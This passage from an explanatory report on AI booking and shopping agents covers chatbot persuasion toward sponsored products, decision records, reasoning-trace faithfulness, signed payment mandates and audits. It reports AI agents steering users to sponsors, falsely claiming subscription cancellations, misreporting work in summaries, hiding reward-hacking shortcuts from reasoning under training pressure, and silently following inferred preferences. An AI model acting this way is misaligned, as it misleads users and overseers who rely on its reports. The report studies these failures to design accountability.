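The differences between groups in the first choice could easily be due to chance. Most people in every group took the dollar. But in the three groups where a chatbot tried to persuade people, about 84% of those who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsors.

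Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots "generated genuine conviction". On this reading, the chatbot helped to form a preference, much as a bookseller's enthusiasm does. Hardly anyone starts with a ranking of 5,495 books, and if people construct many preferences while choosing, as Slovic argued, there may have been no earlier preference to go against. People who had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them were also about as confident as the search group that their book was a good fit.

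The other reading is that the chatbot steered people away from what they preferred and they didn't realise it. Someone who loves long historical novels may have passed over the best one because the chatbot gave it a single dull sentence. She could still like the sponsored book enough to turn down $1. The test measured whether she preferred her book to $1, not whether she preferred it to the book she would otherwise have chosen. Similarly, a price-minded traveller in hotel C wouldn't give up her room for $1, though she would have been better off in B. The averages also combine people who chose sponsored books with people who didn't, so they may hide some regret among those who did.

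The second round of choices doesn't settle the question. Keep rates fell by about five points in the persuaded groups and by only one in the search group. Some people may have realised they valued the book less than they had thought, while others may just have resented the manipulation. The labelled group's rate fell as much as the others', even though its members had already seen which books were sponsored. A better test would show everyone neutral descriptions of all the books they had seen and let them swap for free. If people who had chosen sponsored books swapped much more often than people who had used the search page, that would be good evidence of betrayal.

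On either reading, the chatbot's recommendations were unfaithful. The software picked the sponsored books at random, and about a third of the participants chose a sponsored book but would probably have chosen a different one if the descriptions had been neutral. If the software had picked other books, the chatbot would have promoted those just as strongly. This breaches the invariance condition regardless of how satisfied the readers were.

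The two readings differ over what the user lost. The price-minded traveller already knows what ten minutes are worth to her, so choosing C leaves her $12.50 worse off even if she enjoys her stay. Another traveller might not have known what ten minutes were worth to her until the agent described the short walk from C, so there would be no earlier figure from which to calculate a loss. But C would still have paid to influence her preference.

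## Decision records that people can understand

The traveller can learn from a disclosure that hotel C pays a commission, but to judge the booking she also needs to know how the agent chose it. A decision record is a stored account of what the agent was asked, what it considered, which criteria it used to choose, and what it did.

### Explanations, traces and logs

People use the word "record" for three things. An explanation is what the agent writes after it has chosen, such as "Hotel C is quiet and close to the venue." A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which might include "B is cheaper, but this user seems busy." A log is a list of actions that the software around the model stores as they happen, including searches, results and reservations. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes much the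 same distinction.

The log is the best evidence of what the agent did, because the model doesn't write it. But it contains few reasons for the agent's choices. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) defines a typical entry. Before an agent uses a tool, a separate service checks the request against an organisation's rules and allows it, refuses it or asks for a person's approval. The service then stores the request, the result of every rule, the version of the rules and an identifying number. An entry like this could show that the agent was allowed to reserve C, but not why it preferred C to B.

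*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller entry that includes the whole chain of people and agents who delegated the task and whether the system carried out each decision. The last detail would have exposed the agents in Liu's test that reported cancelling subscriptions they had not cancelled. *Work Agents* (2026) comes closer to recording reasons. Its design has the surrounding software store each decision with the goal it serves, the constraints that applied and references to the evidence. If an agent recalculates a company's growth rate, for example, the record shows which figures it compared and why it considered them comparable.

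### A record for hotel C

According to Raza and colleagues, people who receive an agent's recommendation want to know why they got it, how the agent arrived at it and what it means for them. When the agent has chosen among sellers, answering those questions requires six kinds of information: the criteria and where they came from, the options the agent found and dropped, the evidence, any payment, the permission the agent relied on, and what would have changed the choice.

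Suppose the agent has reserved hotel C for the hurried traveller, who asked for "a quiet hotel near the venue, under $200". Her record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria you gave | Quiet, near the venue, under $200 |
| Criteria the agent added | "Quiet" is the guests' noise rating and "near" is minutes to the venue. Quiet counts for 50%, closeness for 40% and savings for 10%, which values a minute at $20. The agent estimated these weights from your past bookings, and you haven't confirmed them. |
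| Options found | A, B and C. The search returned no others. |
| Options dropped | A (total score 4.6) is noisy. B (5.3) is as quiet as C (7.05) and $25 cheaper, but ten minutes further away. |
| Evidence | Prices are from the hotels' listings, and the agent didn't check for extra fees. Noise ratings are from the platform. Travel times are from a map. |
| Payment | C pays the platform for placement and pays us $19.50 if you stay. The agent chose C again when we reran the search without either payment. |
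| Permission | You allowed free, refundable reservations under $200. The agent paid nothing and didn't share your passport number. |
| What would have changed the choice | The agent would have chosen B if a minute were worth less than $2.50 to you, if C were at least 14 minutes from the venue, if C's noise rating were below 4.5, or if fees brought C's price to $200. |

The second row matters most because the traveller never said that a minute was worth $20, and the agent's estimate could easily be wrong. If the thrifty traveller received this record by mistake, she could see at once that the agent had misjudged her.

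The record also makes some kinds of cheating harder. Suppose the operator secretly adds 0.78 points to C when it books for the thrifty traveller. C's total is then 5.73, but anyone who applies her weights to the listed figures will get 4.95. To hide this, the operator would also have to falsify the weights or the evidence, and she might notice. The record can't show hotels that the search tool left out.

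### Whether models report what influenced them

The software can fill in the options, prices and permission without asking the model. The criteria are harder to record if the model chose the hotel by reading the listings and forming an overall judgement. The operator then has to rely on the model's own account of what it considered.

Researchers call such an account faithful if it reflects what actually influenced the answer. An account can be faithful even when the choice it explains was not faithful to the user's preferences, as when an agent truthfully writes, "I chose C because it pays us."

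The usual test is to plant a hint and check whether the model's reasoning trace shows that it used the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used two methods to judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

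Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.7% of the traces faithful. The other method found 82.6% faithful on the same cases. It counted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as a mention of the professor, as faithful, and a panel of three models judged the rest. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models, moving Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. Sonnet had to determine whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the phrase search accepted any mention of it. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9% according to Sonnet and 97.3% according to the phrase search. An agent could likewise mention that C is a sponsor without admitting that this affected its choice. A claim that an agent's traces are "80% faithful" therefore means little without a definition of "faithful".

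Final answers, the part that users normally read, were much less informative than the traces. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the instructions were to select one answer, so a model had little reason to discuss its influences in the final answer. An agent that has to explain its choice might mention more of them.

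Explanations can also misstate what the agent did. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models misrepresented their work in closing summaries, often without any sign in the trace that they planned to deceive. A typical trace contained only a remark like "Let me summarize what I've done," so reading it would not have warned a user that the summary was inaccurate.

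### Preferences the agent finds for itself

A search agent often learns about its user from old emails or bookings that it retrieves with a tool. In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces record the use of such information in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's views. The cue appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

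Gema and colleagues counted how often the answer followed the preference and how often the trace stated the decision to tailor the answer. Mentioning the preference was not enough. They combined the two rates into a measure of how often models followed a cue silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those answers whose trace states the decision)

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those have traces that state the decision, then 20% of all answers follow the cue but have traces that don't state it.

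All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Every model's rate was lowest when both conditions applied, as when an agent infers what the traveller wants from her old bookings. The agent may be right to use those bookings, but she can't correct the inference if the trace doesn't mention it.

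The cues concerned politics, ethics and expertise, so the exact rates may not apply to shopping. The models that judged the traces also disagreed about the rates. But the main comparisons are fairly convincing because a second judge reproduced them and they were consistent across 15 models.

Asking the models to be more open did not reliably help. Instructing them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between how often they silently followed cues in tool results and in user messages for seven models, but widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed cues in user messages more often. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

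Having another model read the traces didn't help much either. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect when the largest model in each of eight families had tailored its answer. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning trace as well as the answer raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cues were in user messages, and made no detectable difference when they came from tools.

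### Whether leaving something out makes an account false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests classify incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's computation involves so many interacting numbers that any short description must leave most of it out. A trace may accurately describe part of the real reasoning without mentioning the hint.

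They first repeated the usual test on three small models, and at least 80% of traces failed it. They then applied other tests to the failed traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the trace even when the trace didn't mention the hint. Similarly, an agent might dwell on C's short walk because C is a sponsor, and then choose C because of the walk.

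When Zaman and Srivastava gave the models 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases, but the other two did so in less than 50%. Extra attempts had little effect when the hint was in metadata or formatting. So incompleteness explains only some of the omissions.

Their objection is a good reason not to call every omission a lie. But the traveller still needs to know about the commission, whether or not the other stated reasons are real. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. The operator can fix an incomplete account by adding the missing items from other sources, such as its own payment records, but this won't help if the stated reasons had no influence on the choice.

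A model's written reasoning seems to influence its answer more when the task is harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a model's correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. On the mathematics, it usually ignored the altered step and still reached the right answer. Jia and Mu tested only small models, and one trained for reasoning was less affected by the errors. But if shopping agents behave similarly, their written reasoning will be least informative about easy choices, where the model could have reached the same answer without it.

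### Beliefs that don't appear in the record

A record can describe every step accurately and still not show why the agent took those steps. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents identical data under different labels. In the medical task, the agents analysed 20,000 invented health records to see whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was labelled as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or "X". Yang had already found that all four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

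The data contained a real harmful effect, but an agent could make it look smaller by adjusting for medical visits and medication recorded after the exposure. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis with this adjustment in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in only 12% of the vaccine runs but in all of the alcohol runs.

One possible explanation is that the adjustment seemed more medically appropriate for a vaccine. Yang tested this with data in which the exposure had no effect but the same adjustment made it look harmful. With these data, GLM-5.2 preferred the adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed a similar reversal. At least some agents therefore seem to have favoured whichever analysis supported what they already believed. Claude Opus 4.8 never preferred the adjustment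 in this test, so the evidence that it did the same is weaker.

Prior beliefs can be reasonable, since a doctor should also be more surprised by a harmful vaccine than by harmful alcohol. But the user didn't supply the agent's beliefs and can't see them. Yang kept the agents' commands, their code and whatever reasoning text the developers made available. Someone reading one vaccine run would have seen only a debatable adjustment, and would have had to compare it with the alcohol runs to see the pattern. A hotel agent might likewise dismiss a noise complaint about a famous chain as a one-off but treat the same complaint about an independent hotel as decisive, and either record would look reasonable on its own.

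More precise instructions reduced the effect. When Yang gave GLM-5.2 a clearer definition of what it should estimate, the gap between its rates of finding harm for alcohol and for the vaccine fell from 88 percentage points to 72. The gap fell to 54 points when Yang also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent. Its traces suggest this was because it often applied a fixed rule regardless of the intermediate results.

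### How training can make a trace less honest

Developers could make traces less informative by trying to improve them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run on reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. The run, which was not part of any product, applied training pressure to the model's written reasoning as well as its behaviour.

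During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty likely caused the model to mention them less.

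An operator could accidentally produce the same effect in a shopping agent. People trust a chatbot less when it discloses its advertising, so training on user ratings might discourage the agent from mentioning commissions without removing its preference for sponsors. A regulator could make this worse by penalising traces that mention commissions. A trace that doesn't mention payment is therefore weak evidence that payment had no influence, especially if the operator has trained the model on what its traces contain.

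### Criteria the user can edit

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by storing the criteria before the search begins. An agent that has already seen the hotels can define "near" to suit one of them, whereas an agent with a stored definition has to apply it to whatever it finds. Yang's results suggest that storing the criteria first would reduce the influence of an agent's prior beliefs, though probably not eliminate it.

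The traveller should also be able to edit the criteria, as Sharma and Suchdev suggest for research reports. She could edit a statement like "A minute is worth $20 to you" more easily than the weights. If she changed the figure to $1.25, the agent would choose B.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a sample record of how such a correction could work. An agent diagnoses an equipment fault, using a fixed formula to score the arguments for each cause. A faulty sensor scores 0.91 and a faulty linkage 0.84. A human reviewer rejects one argument because it doesn't apply to this unit, and adds another because replacing the sensor didn't fix the fault. The sensor's score falls to −1.02, and the diagnosis changes to a faulty linkage. The record keeps both sets of scores, the changes and the reviewer's reasons. The case is only a demonstration, but it is a good model for a hotel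 record because a person can dispute one step and see whether the result changes.

Fixing the criteria in advance suits some users better than others. A traveller may not know what ten minutes are worth to her until she has compared B and C, so she needs to be able to change her mind during the search. The record should keep the old value, the new one and what the agent told her in between. If she raised the value just after reading a glowing description of C's location, the description may have influenced her.

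### Scores and reruns outside the model

Once the criteria are fixed, an ordinary program can calculate the scores. The model doesn't have to explain how it weighed price against distance, because the program did the weighing. The program can also easily produce the last row of the hotel record by changing one figure at a time and finding the point at which B scores higher than C.

The model can still influence the result through the figures it supplies. It might score "some street noise at weekends" as 8 for hotel C and 5 for hotel B. The record therefore needs a source for every figure. Where the model has to interpret reviews, the operator could hide the hotels' names and payments from it. Hiding the names would also make it harder for the model to favour a famous chain.

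Some choices, such as a wedding dress, don't fit a formula, so the model has to form an overall judgement. The operator can then find out what mattered only by rerunning the request with one criterion changed. If the agent makes the same choice after the user's budget doubles, price probably had little influence, regardless of the agent's explanation. Because agents vary from run to run, the operator would have to repeat both versions several times, which might cost more than it is worth for a cheap purchase. The operator does the reruns itself, so the user still has to trust that it reports them honestly and that nobody has altered the log.

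### How much to show

A complete record of even a simple booking could run to many pages, with every search, every result and every rule the software checked. Few travellers would read it. It would also contain private material, such as the old emails from which the agent inferred the traveller's preferences. The architecture in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* lets the system remove fields that its rules forbid it to store, but without the emails, a reader of the record can't fully judge whether the inference was reasonable.

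*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) has a model read everything an agent has done and pick out only the one decision that the user most needs to confirm, with one or two pieces of supporting evidence. The model must mark the decision as essential to disclose if it broke an explicit requirement or would probably change what the user does next. It must also distinguish what the agent planned from what the agent did.

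People are far more likely to read a summary this short, but whoever chooses what it includes has considerable power. An operator could instruct the model to highlight the cancellation terms and leave the commission in the full record. It would be safer to require some of the contents by rule. The summary should always include any payment, any requirement the agent didn't meet, and any unconfirmed guess that would change the choice if it were wrong. The detailed record can be one click away, with the underlying log available to anyone investigating a complaint.

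For Hotel C, the message could be: "I reserved Hotel C for $195, and you can cancel for free. I assumed that saving ten minutes is worth $25 to you. If it isn't, Hotel B is the better choice. Hotel C pays us $19.50 if you stay, but I would have chosen it even without the payment." The thrifty traveller could correct the mistake without opening the record.

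## Proving what was authorised and what was done

A record helps the traveller only if nobody has changed it since the booking, but the operator she may be complaining about is usually the one storing it. She and a card company may also disagree about whether she allowed a purchase, and either may have to convince the other. Cryptography can settle some of these disputes without anyone having to trust the operator.

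### Signatures and hash chains

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers called keys. The signer keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a text, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone changes "$200" to "$300" in the text, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the text is unaltered and that someone with the private key signed it, but not that the signer read the text or that the text is true.

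A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of an entry = H(hash of the previous entry, text of this entry)

H is the function that computes the fingerprint. Here is a log with three entries, using invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer):

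| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user allows one room for up to $200 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The search returned hotels A, B and C | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | The agent booked hotel C for $195 | b402 | 93da |

Suppose the operator later deletes hotel B from the second entry, which changes that entry's hash to 5f68. The third entry still contains the old hash, b402, so the two no longer match. The operator could fix the mismatch by recalculating the third entry, but the log would then end in a hash other than 93da. The chain therefore protects the traveller only if she, or someone else outside the operator's control, has kept 93da.

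A chain that has lost its newest entries also looks intact, because the remaining links still match. *No Decision Without a Record* shows this with a database that confirmed entries before saving them to disk. Crashes destroyed the entries for seven decisions that the requesting software had already received, yet every chain passed the check. When the service saved each entry before returning the decision, the log contained every decision it returned in 70 runs, despite crashes, network failures and full disks. However, 4,548 decisions arrived after the requesting software had stopped waiting, so an entry doesn't prove that the action took place.

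Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, found that saving first raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut requests handled per second from about 27,000 to about 240. A traveller wouldn't notice the delay, but a large platform would need many more machines.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds in the current version, 0.2. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, applying to one specific purchase. Version 0.1 instead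 had a "cart mandate" for purchases with the user present, an "intent mandate" for purchases in the user's absence, and a payment mandate.

For the hotel booking, the mandates could contain the following:

| Mandate | Open | Closed | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | One room at hotel A, B or C | One room at hotel C for $195 | The hotel |
| Payment | Up to $200 from this card, by Friday | $195 to hotel C from this card | The user's wallet, the hotel's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

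If the traveller is present, she needs only the closed mandates. The agent puts together the booking, and the hotel signs the details and price. A screen that no language model controls then shows her the purchase, and she approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token, which the agent passes to the hotel with the checkout mandate. Both mandates contain a hash of the booking, so nobody can use her approval to pay for a different one.

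If she will be on a plane, she signs the open mandates before she leaves. They name the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them. When the agent finds a room, it signs the closed mandates and presents them with the open ones. The hotel and the wallet check that the purchase is within her limits. A hotel that can't evaluate one of the limits can refuse until she approves the booking herself.

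These checks run in ordinary software because AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. A hijacked agent could still choose badly, but it couldn't spend $2,000 under a mandate capped at $200.

AP2 lets the traveller sign a mandate with her own key, but it also lets the agent's provider show her the mandate, obtain her consent and sign with the provider's key. In the second case, the signature proves only that the provider vouches for her consent. If the provider is an operator that earns a commission from hotel C, the evidence of her approval comes from a company with an interest in the booking.

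AP2 specifies how to check the evidence in a dispute. The hotel and the payment processor each return a signed receipt after a purchase. An investigator collects the mandates and receipts, verifies the signatures, recalculates the hashes and rechecks the purchase against the limits. If everything matches, the documents are evidence of what the user and each company saw. A card network could then compare them with the traveller's complaint, but AP2 leaves others to set the rules for settling disputes and for how long companies must keep the evidence.

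### Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) announced Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It links the cardholder's identity, instructions and resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, explains that AP2 defines how companies create and share the user's authorisation, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The two can work together, and the alliance is now developing standards from both.

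Both use selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal each detail of a signed document only to a company that needs it. The document contains hashes in place of the hidden details, so Hotel C can confirm that it is on the traveller's list without learning that A and B are on it too.

The industry has not settled on a standard. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would give the companies involved in a payment access to information about what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

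### Checking every action against a mandate

An agent can exceed its permission without spending anything, for example by giving a hotel the traveller's passport number. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a system that checks all of an agent's tool calls. A separate program sits between the agent and its tools, which accept requests only from that program. The user signs a mandate that lists the tools the agent may use and the values it may enter. She also chooses whether each kind of action can run automatically, needs her confirmation or is forbidden.

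When the agent makes a request, the program checks the signature, the expiry date and every limit. It then runs the request, asks the user or refuses. By default, it refuses anything the mandate doesn't cover, and the decision doesn't involve a language model. A mandate could allow the agent to send a hotel the traveller's name and dates but block any request that includes her passport number. Rules like this could have prevented much of the unnecessary sharing in Liu's tests, where agents filled in optional form fields, but only if someone had written one for each field.

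The program records every decision, including refusals, in a hash chain. If the user later approves something the program refused, the program adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged. It regularly sends a summary of the log to an outside timestamping service, so an operator that rewrote old entries would be caught. The operator could still suppress entries made since the last timestamp. Racioppi is still building the system and has not reported any test results.

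### Receipts from the party that receives the action

Even a tamper-proof log can be false from the start if the agent or its operator writes it. In Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives the agent's request writes the evidence instead. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works in four steps:

1. The agent presents a signed authorisation token that contains the user's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute a different key without breaking the signature.
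2. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.
4. The user finds the receipt with her token, checks the signature and decrypts it.

AP2 uses a similar idea for purchases, with receipts from hotels and payment processors, but Sello could cover any action. If a subscription company issued receipts, an agent that falsely reported a cancellation, as some did in Liu's tests, would have no receipt to support its claim. A hotel platform could issue receipts for searches too. If the operator deleted hotel B from the results, the shortened list wouldn't match the hash in the platform's receipt. This wouldn't help if the platform itself had left out B.

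A missing receipt is weaker evidence than a false one. The public log might return ten receipts when there are twenty, and the user couldn't tell. There is also no receipt when an agent uses a service that doesn't issue them, and a service could collude with the operator. Receipts take little computing time, at about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to check on a laptop, not counting the time to send them to a public log. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera acknowledges that none had adopted Sello.

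### Whether signed intent secures a faithful choice

Supporters of these systems vary in how much they claim. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, makes the more modest claim that agents need verifiable authorisation and limits. Fourez goes further, presenting Verifiable Intent as a response to the harder question of whether an agent is "doing exactly what we asked". AP2's documentation also says that signed proof of intent addresses the risk that an agent will misinterpret its user.

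Suppose the thrifty traveller signs the open mandates for one room at A, B or C for up to $200. The agent books C for $195 because C pays a commission. The signatures are valid, nobody has altered the text, and the price is within the limit, but she is $12.50 worse off than she would have been with B.

If she signed with her own key or the provider is honest, the signature establishes that the limits are the ones she approved, but not how carefully she read them. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules still approved most of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Signing those approvals would have made them easier to prove, but wouldn't have made people consider them more carefully.

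The agent also writes the mandate before she signs it, so a misinterpretation can become part of what she authorises. If the agent takes "near" to mean within ten minutes, it will list only A and C. She may sign without noticing that a hotel is missing, and the operator can then cite her signature in its defence. AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding of the task to her before it buys in her absence. In version 0.1, the mandate could include that understanding in plain language. Version 0.2 has no mandate field for it, which could make it harder to prove later that the agent misunderstood her.

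Checking that the agent stayed within her limits is the most reliable step, because software can compare a $195 price with a $200 limit without judgement. But Shimizu and colleagues found that models already tend to respect such limits when they aren't under attack, while still buying products that match the user's taste poorly. A spending mandate is therefore useful mainly against hijacked or faulty agents, and does little to prevent poor matches.

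The argument fails at the last step, which infers that a permitted choice is a faithful one. All three hotels satisfy "under $200", so the mandate doesn't favour any of them. An agent that books B for the thrifty traveller and an agent that takes a commission and books C can both produce a complete set of valid documents. Racioppi recognises this limit, writing that constraints bound "authority, not judgment", and AP2's promise is only to limit the harm from a poor choice.

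Stone (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for resolving disputes over agents' transactions. The protocol separates disputes that software can settle, such as whether a signature is valid, from disputes about whether the result met the user's request. Stone cites data from the arbitration service Kleros in which about 40% of cases were about an unclear specification rather than whether something had happened. The distinction is sound, although Stone's company would select the arbitrators and so has an interest in showing that they are needed.

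Even arbitration might not help the thrifty traveller. Hotel C is quiet, near the venue and under $200, so it meets every requirement she stated. Stone's draft currently covers only transactions between US businesses. If its fees applied to her, she would pay $19.50 to contest a $195 booking on which she lost $12.50, and she would get the fee back only if she won.

### Richer mandates

The traveller could sign a more detailed mandate, but she would have to make more of the decision herself.

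| The thrifty traveller's mandate | Hotels that qualify | What she has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| At most $200 | A, B and C | Her spending limit |
| At most $200, with a quiet score of at least 7 | B and C | How quiet the hotel must be |
| The best score under her weights | B | What quiet, money and time are worth to her |
| Hotel B only | B | Which hotel she wants |

AP2 can already express the first and last of these. Its standard limits cover things such as sellers, specific items, amounts and dates, and developers can add new types if they define how to check them. The problem with a quiet score is that the hotel checks the checkout mandate, so hotel C would be certifying its own quietness. A signed rating from an independent inspector would be better evidence.

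Hotel C also can't check whether it has the best score, because that depends on offers from other hotels. The agent could attach signed offers from A and B, but it could leave out B's, and any offers it did attach would show C its competitors' prices. If C can't evaluate the limit, it has to refuse the booking or ask the traveller to approve it, which interrupts the traveller when the mandate was supposed to avoid that.

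If the mandate fixed the weights before the search, the traveller would also have to sign again to revise them after seeing the options. It would be simpler to put firm requirements in the mandate and the weights in a hash-chained log. If the operator gave her the latest hash before the search, she could later prove that nobody had changed the weights after seeing the hotels.

### Complete logs and privacy

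To judge whether C was the right hotel, an investigator needs the rejected options, the traveller's weights and perhaps the old emails from which the agent inferred them. A card company can check that $195 is within the traveller's limit without reading her email, but nobody can check what the agent inferred from her emails without reading them. Fourez writes that "trust and privacy are not tradeoffs" because selective disclosure shares only what each party needs. This is plausible when the only question is whether a payment was authorised.

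Hashing the private details doesn't hide them if they are easy to guess, as Beshane points out. If a log contains the hash of the traveller's spending limit, anyone can compute the hash of every whole-dollar amount up to $1,000 and find the one that matches. AP2 therefore requires software to add random text to each hidden detail before hashing it. Encrypted receipts can also reveal information. Sello's public log shows which service signed each receipt and which token the agent used, so an observer could see that the same agent had contacted a clinic five times in a week.

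The traveller could keep the full encrypted record herself and give outsiders only its hash. In a dispute, she could reveal the relevant entries and prove that they were unchanged. This protects her privacy and gives her good evidence about her own booking. But if the operator gives C a small advantage in every search, the pattern may be visible only across many travellers' records, and few people would hand over their emails to recover $12.50.

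## How audits test whether an agent serves its user

Finding a small advantage that an operator gives hotel C in thousands of searches requires an audit of the agent. An audit checks a stated claim against evidence, using a decision rule that specifies in advance which findings would support or contradict the claim. With the right records or tests, an auditor can check "commissions did not raise hotel C's chance of selection in March", but not "our agent puts travellers first", because it is unclear what would count against the second claim.

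### Claims that records can settle

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to get the records. One proven violation contradicts a claim that every action followed a policy. The records support the claim only if they cover every relevant action and show that each one complied. If they establish neither a violation nor full compliance, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

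Zhao applies this approach to six claims that companies often make about their agents.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Run records that identify the same model, tool descriptions and controls | Whether the documentation covers the controls around the model |
| We log every external action | A match, in both directions, between the agent's log and a separate record that every action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
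| A person approves every external message | A separate server's record of an approval that covers the message's details and was valid at the time | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy's text and version, checked against the records of actions and approvals | Rules that need interpretation, such as "reveal no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hashes that match a checkpoint held by an outsider, plus a record the agent doesn't write | Events that no second record covers |
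| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, a repeat of the test, and a comparison with a trivial method on each data source | Whether the result holds in a new setting |

The last row matters because a score can look good even when a trivial method does nearly as well. In Zhao's example, a detector of excessive permissions scored 0.654 out of 1, while a method that flagged everything scored 0.601.

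Zhao also invents a firm whose agent may email documents to outsiders only after a person approves the recipient and the attachment on a separate server. One email went out after somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it. That email alone contradicts the firm's claim for March. The firm had lost the server's log for the hour when another email went out. That email may have been approved, so the verdict on it is undecidable, and the auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault.

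Zhao proves that if an auditor reads only records the company wrote, no reliable rule can support a claim that no violation occurred. The company could have left out a violation, and its records would look the same. Signing the log doesn't help. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain on an agent's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

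Records can also show whether a choice suited the user if her criterion is precise, though none of the six claims is about that. In one task from *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by agents, the user wants every item rated below 4.2 moved from her Amazon cart to her wish list. A sponsored umbrella in the cart is rated 4.0, so an auditor only has to check whether it is still there.

The operator of a hotel-booking agent could similarly claim that its agent always books the hotel that scores highest under the weights the traveller confirmed. If the records show that the thrifty traveller's agent found hotel B, which scored 5.45, and hotel C, which scored 4.95, but booked C, the claim is false. If the operator didn't keep the search results, an auditor can't tell whether the claim is true. If the traveller never confirmed any weights, the auditor can't calculate the scores.

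### What operators have to record

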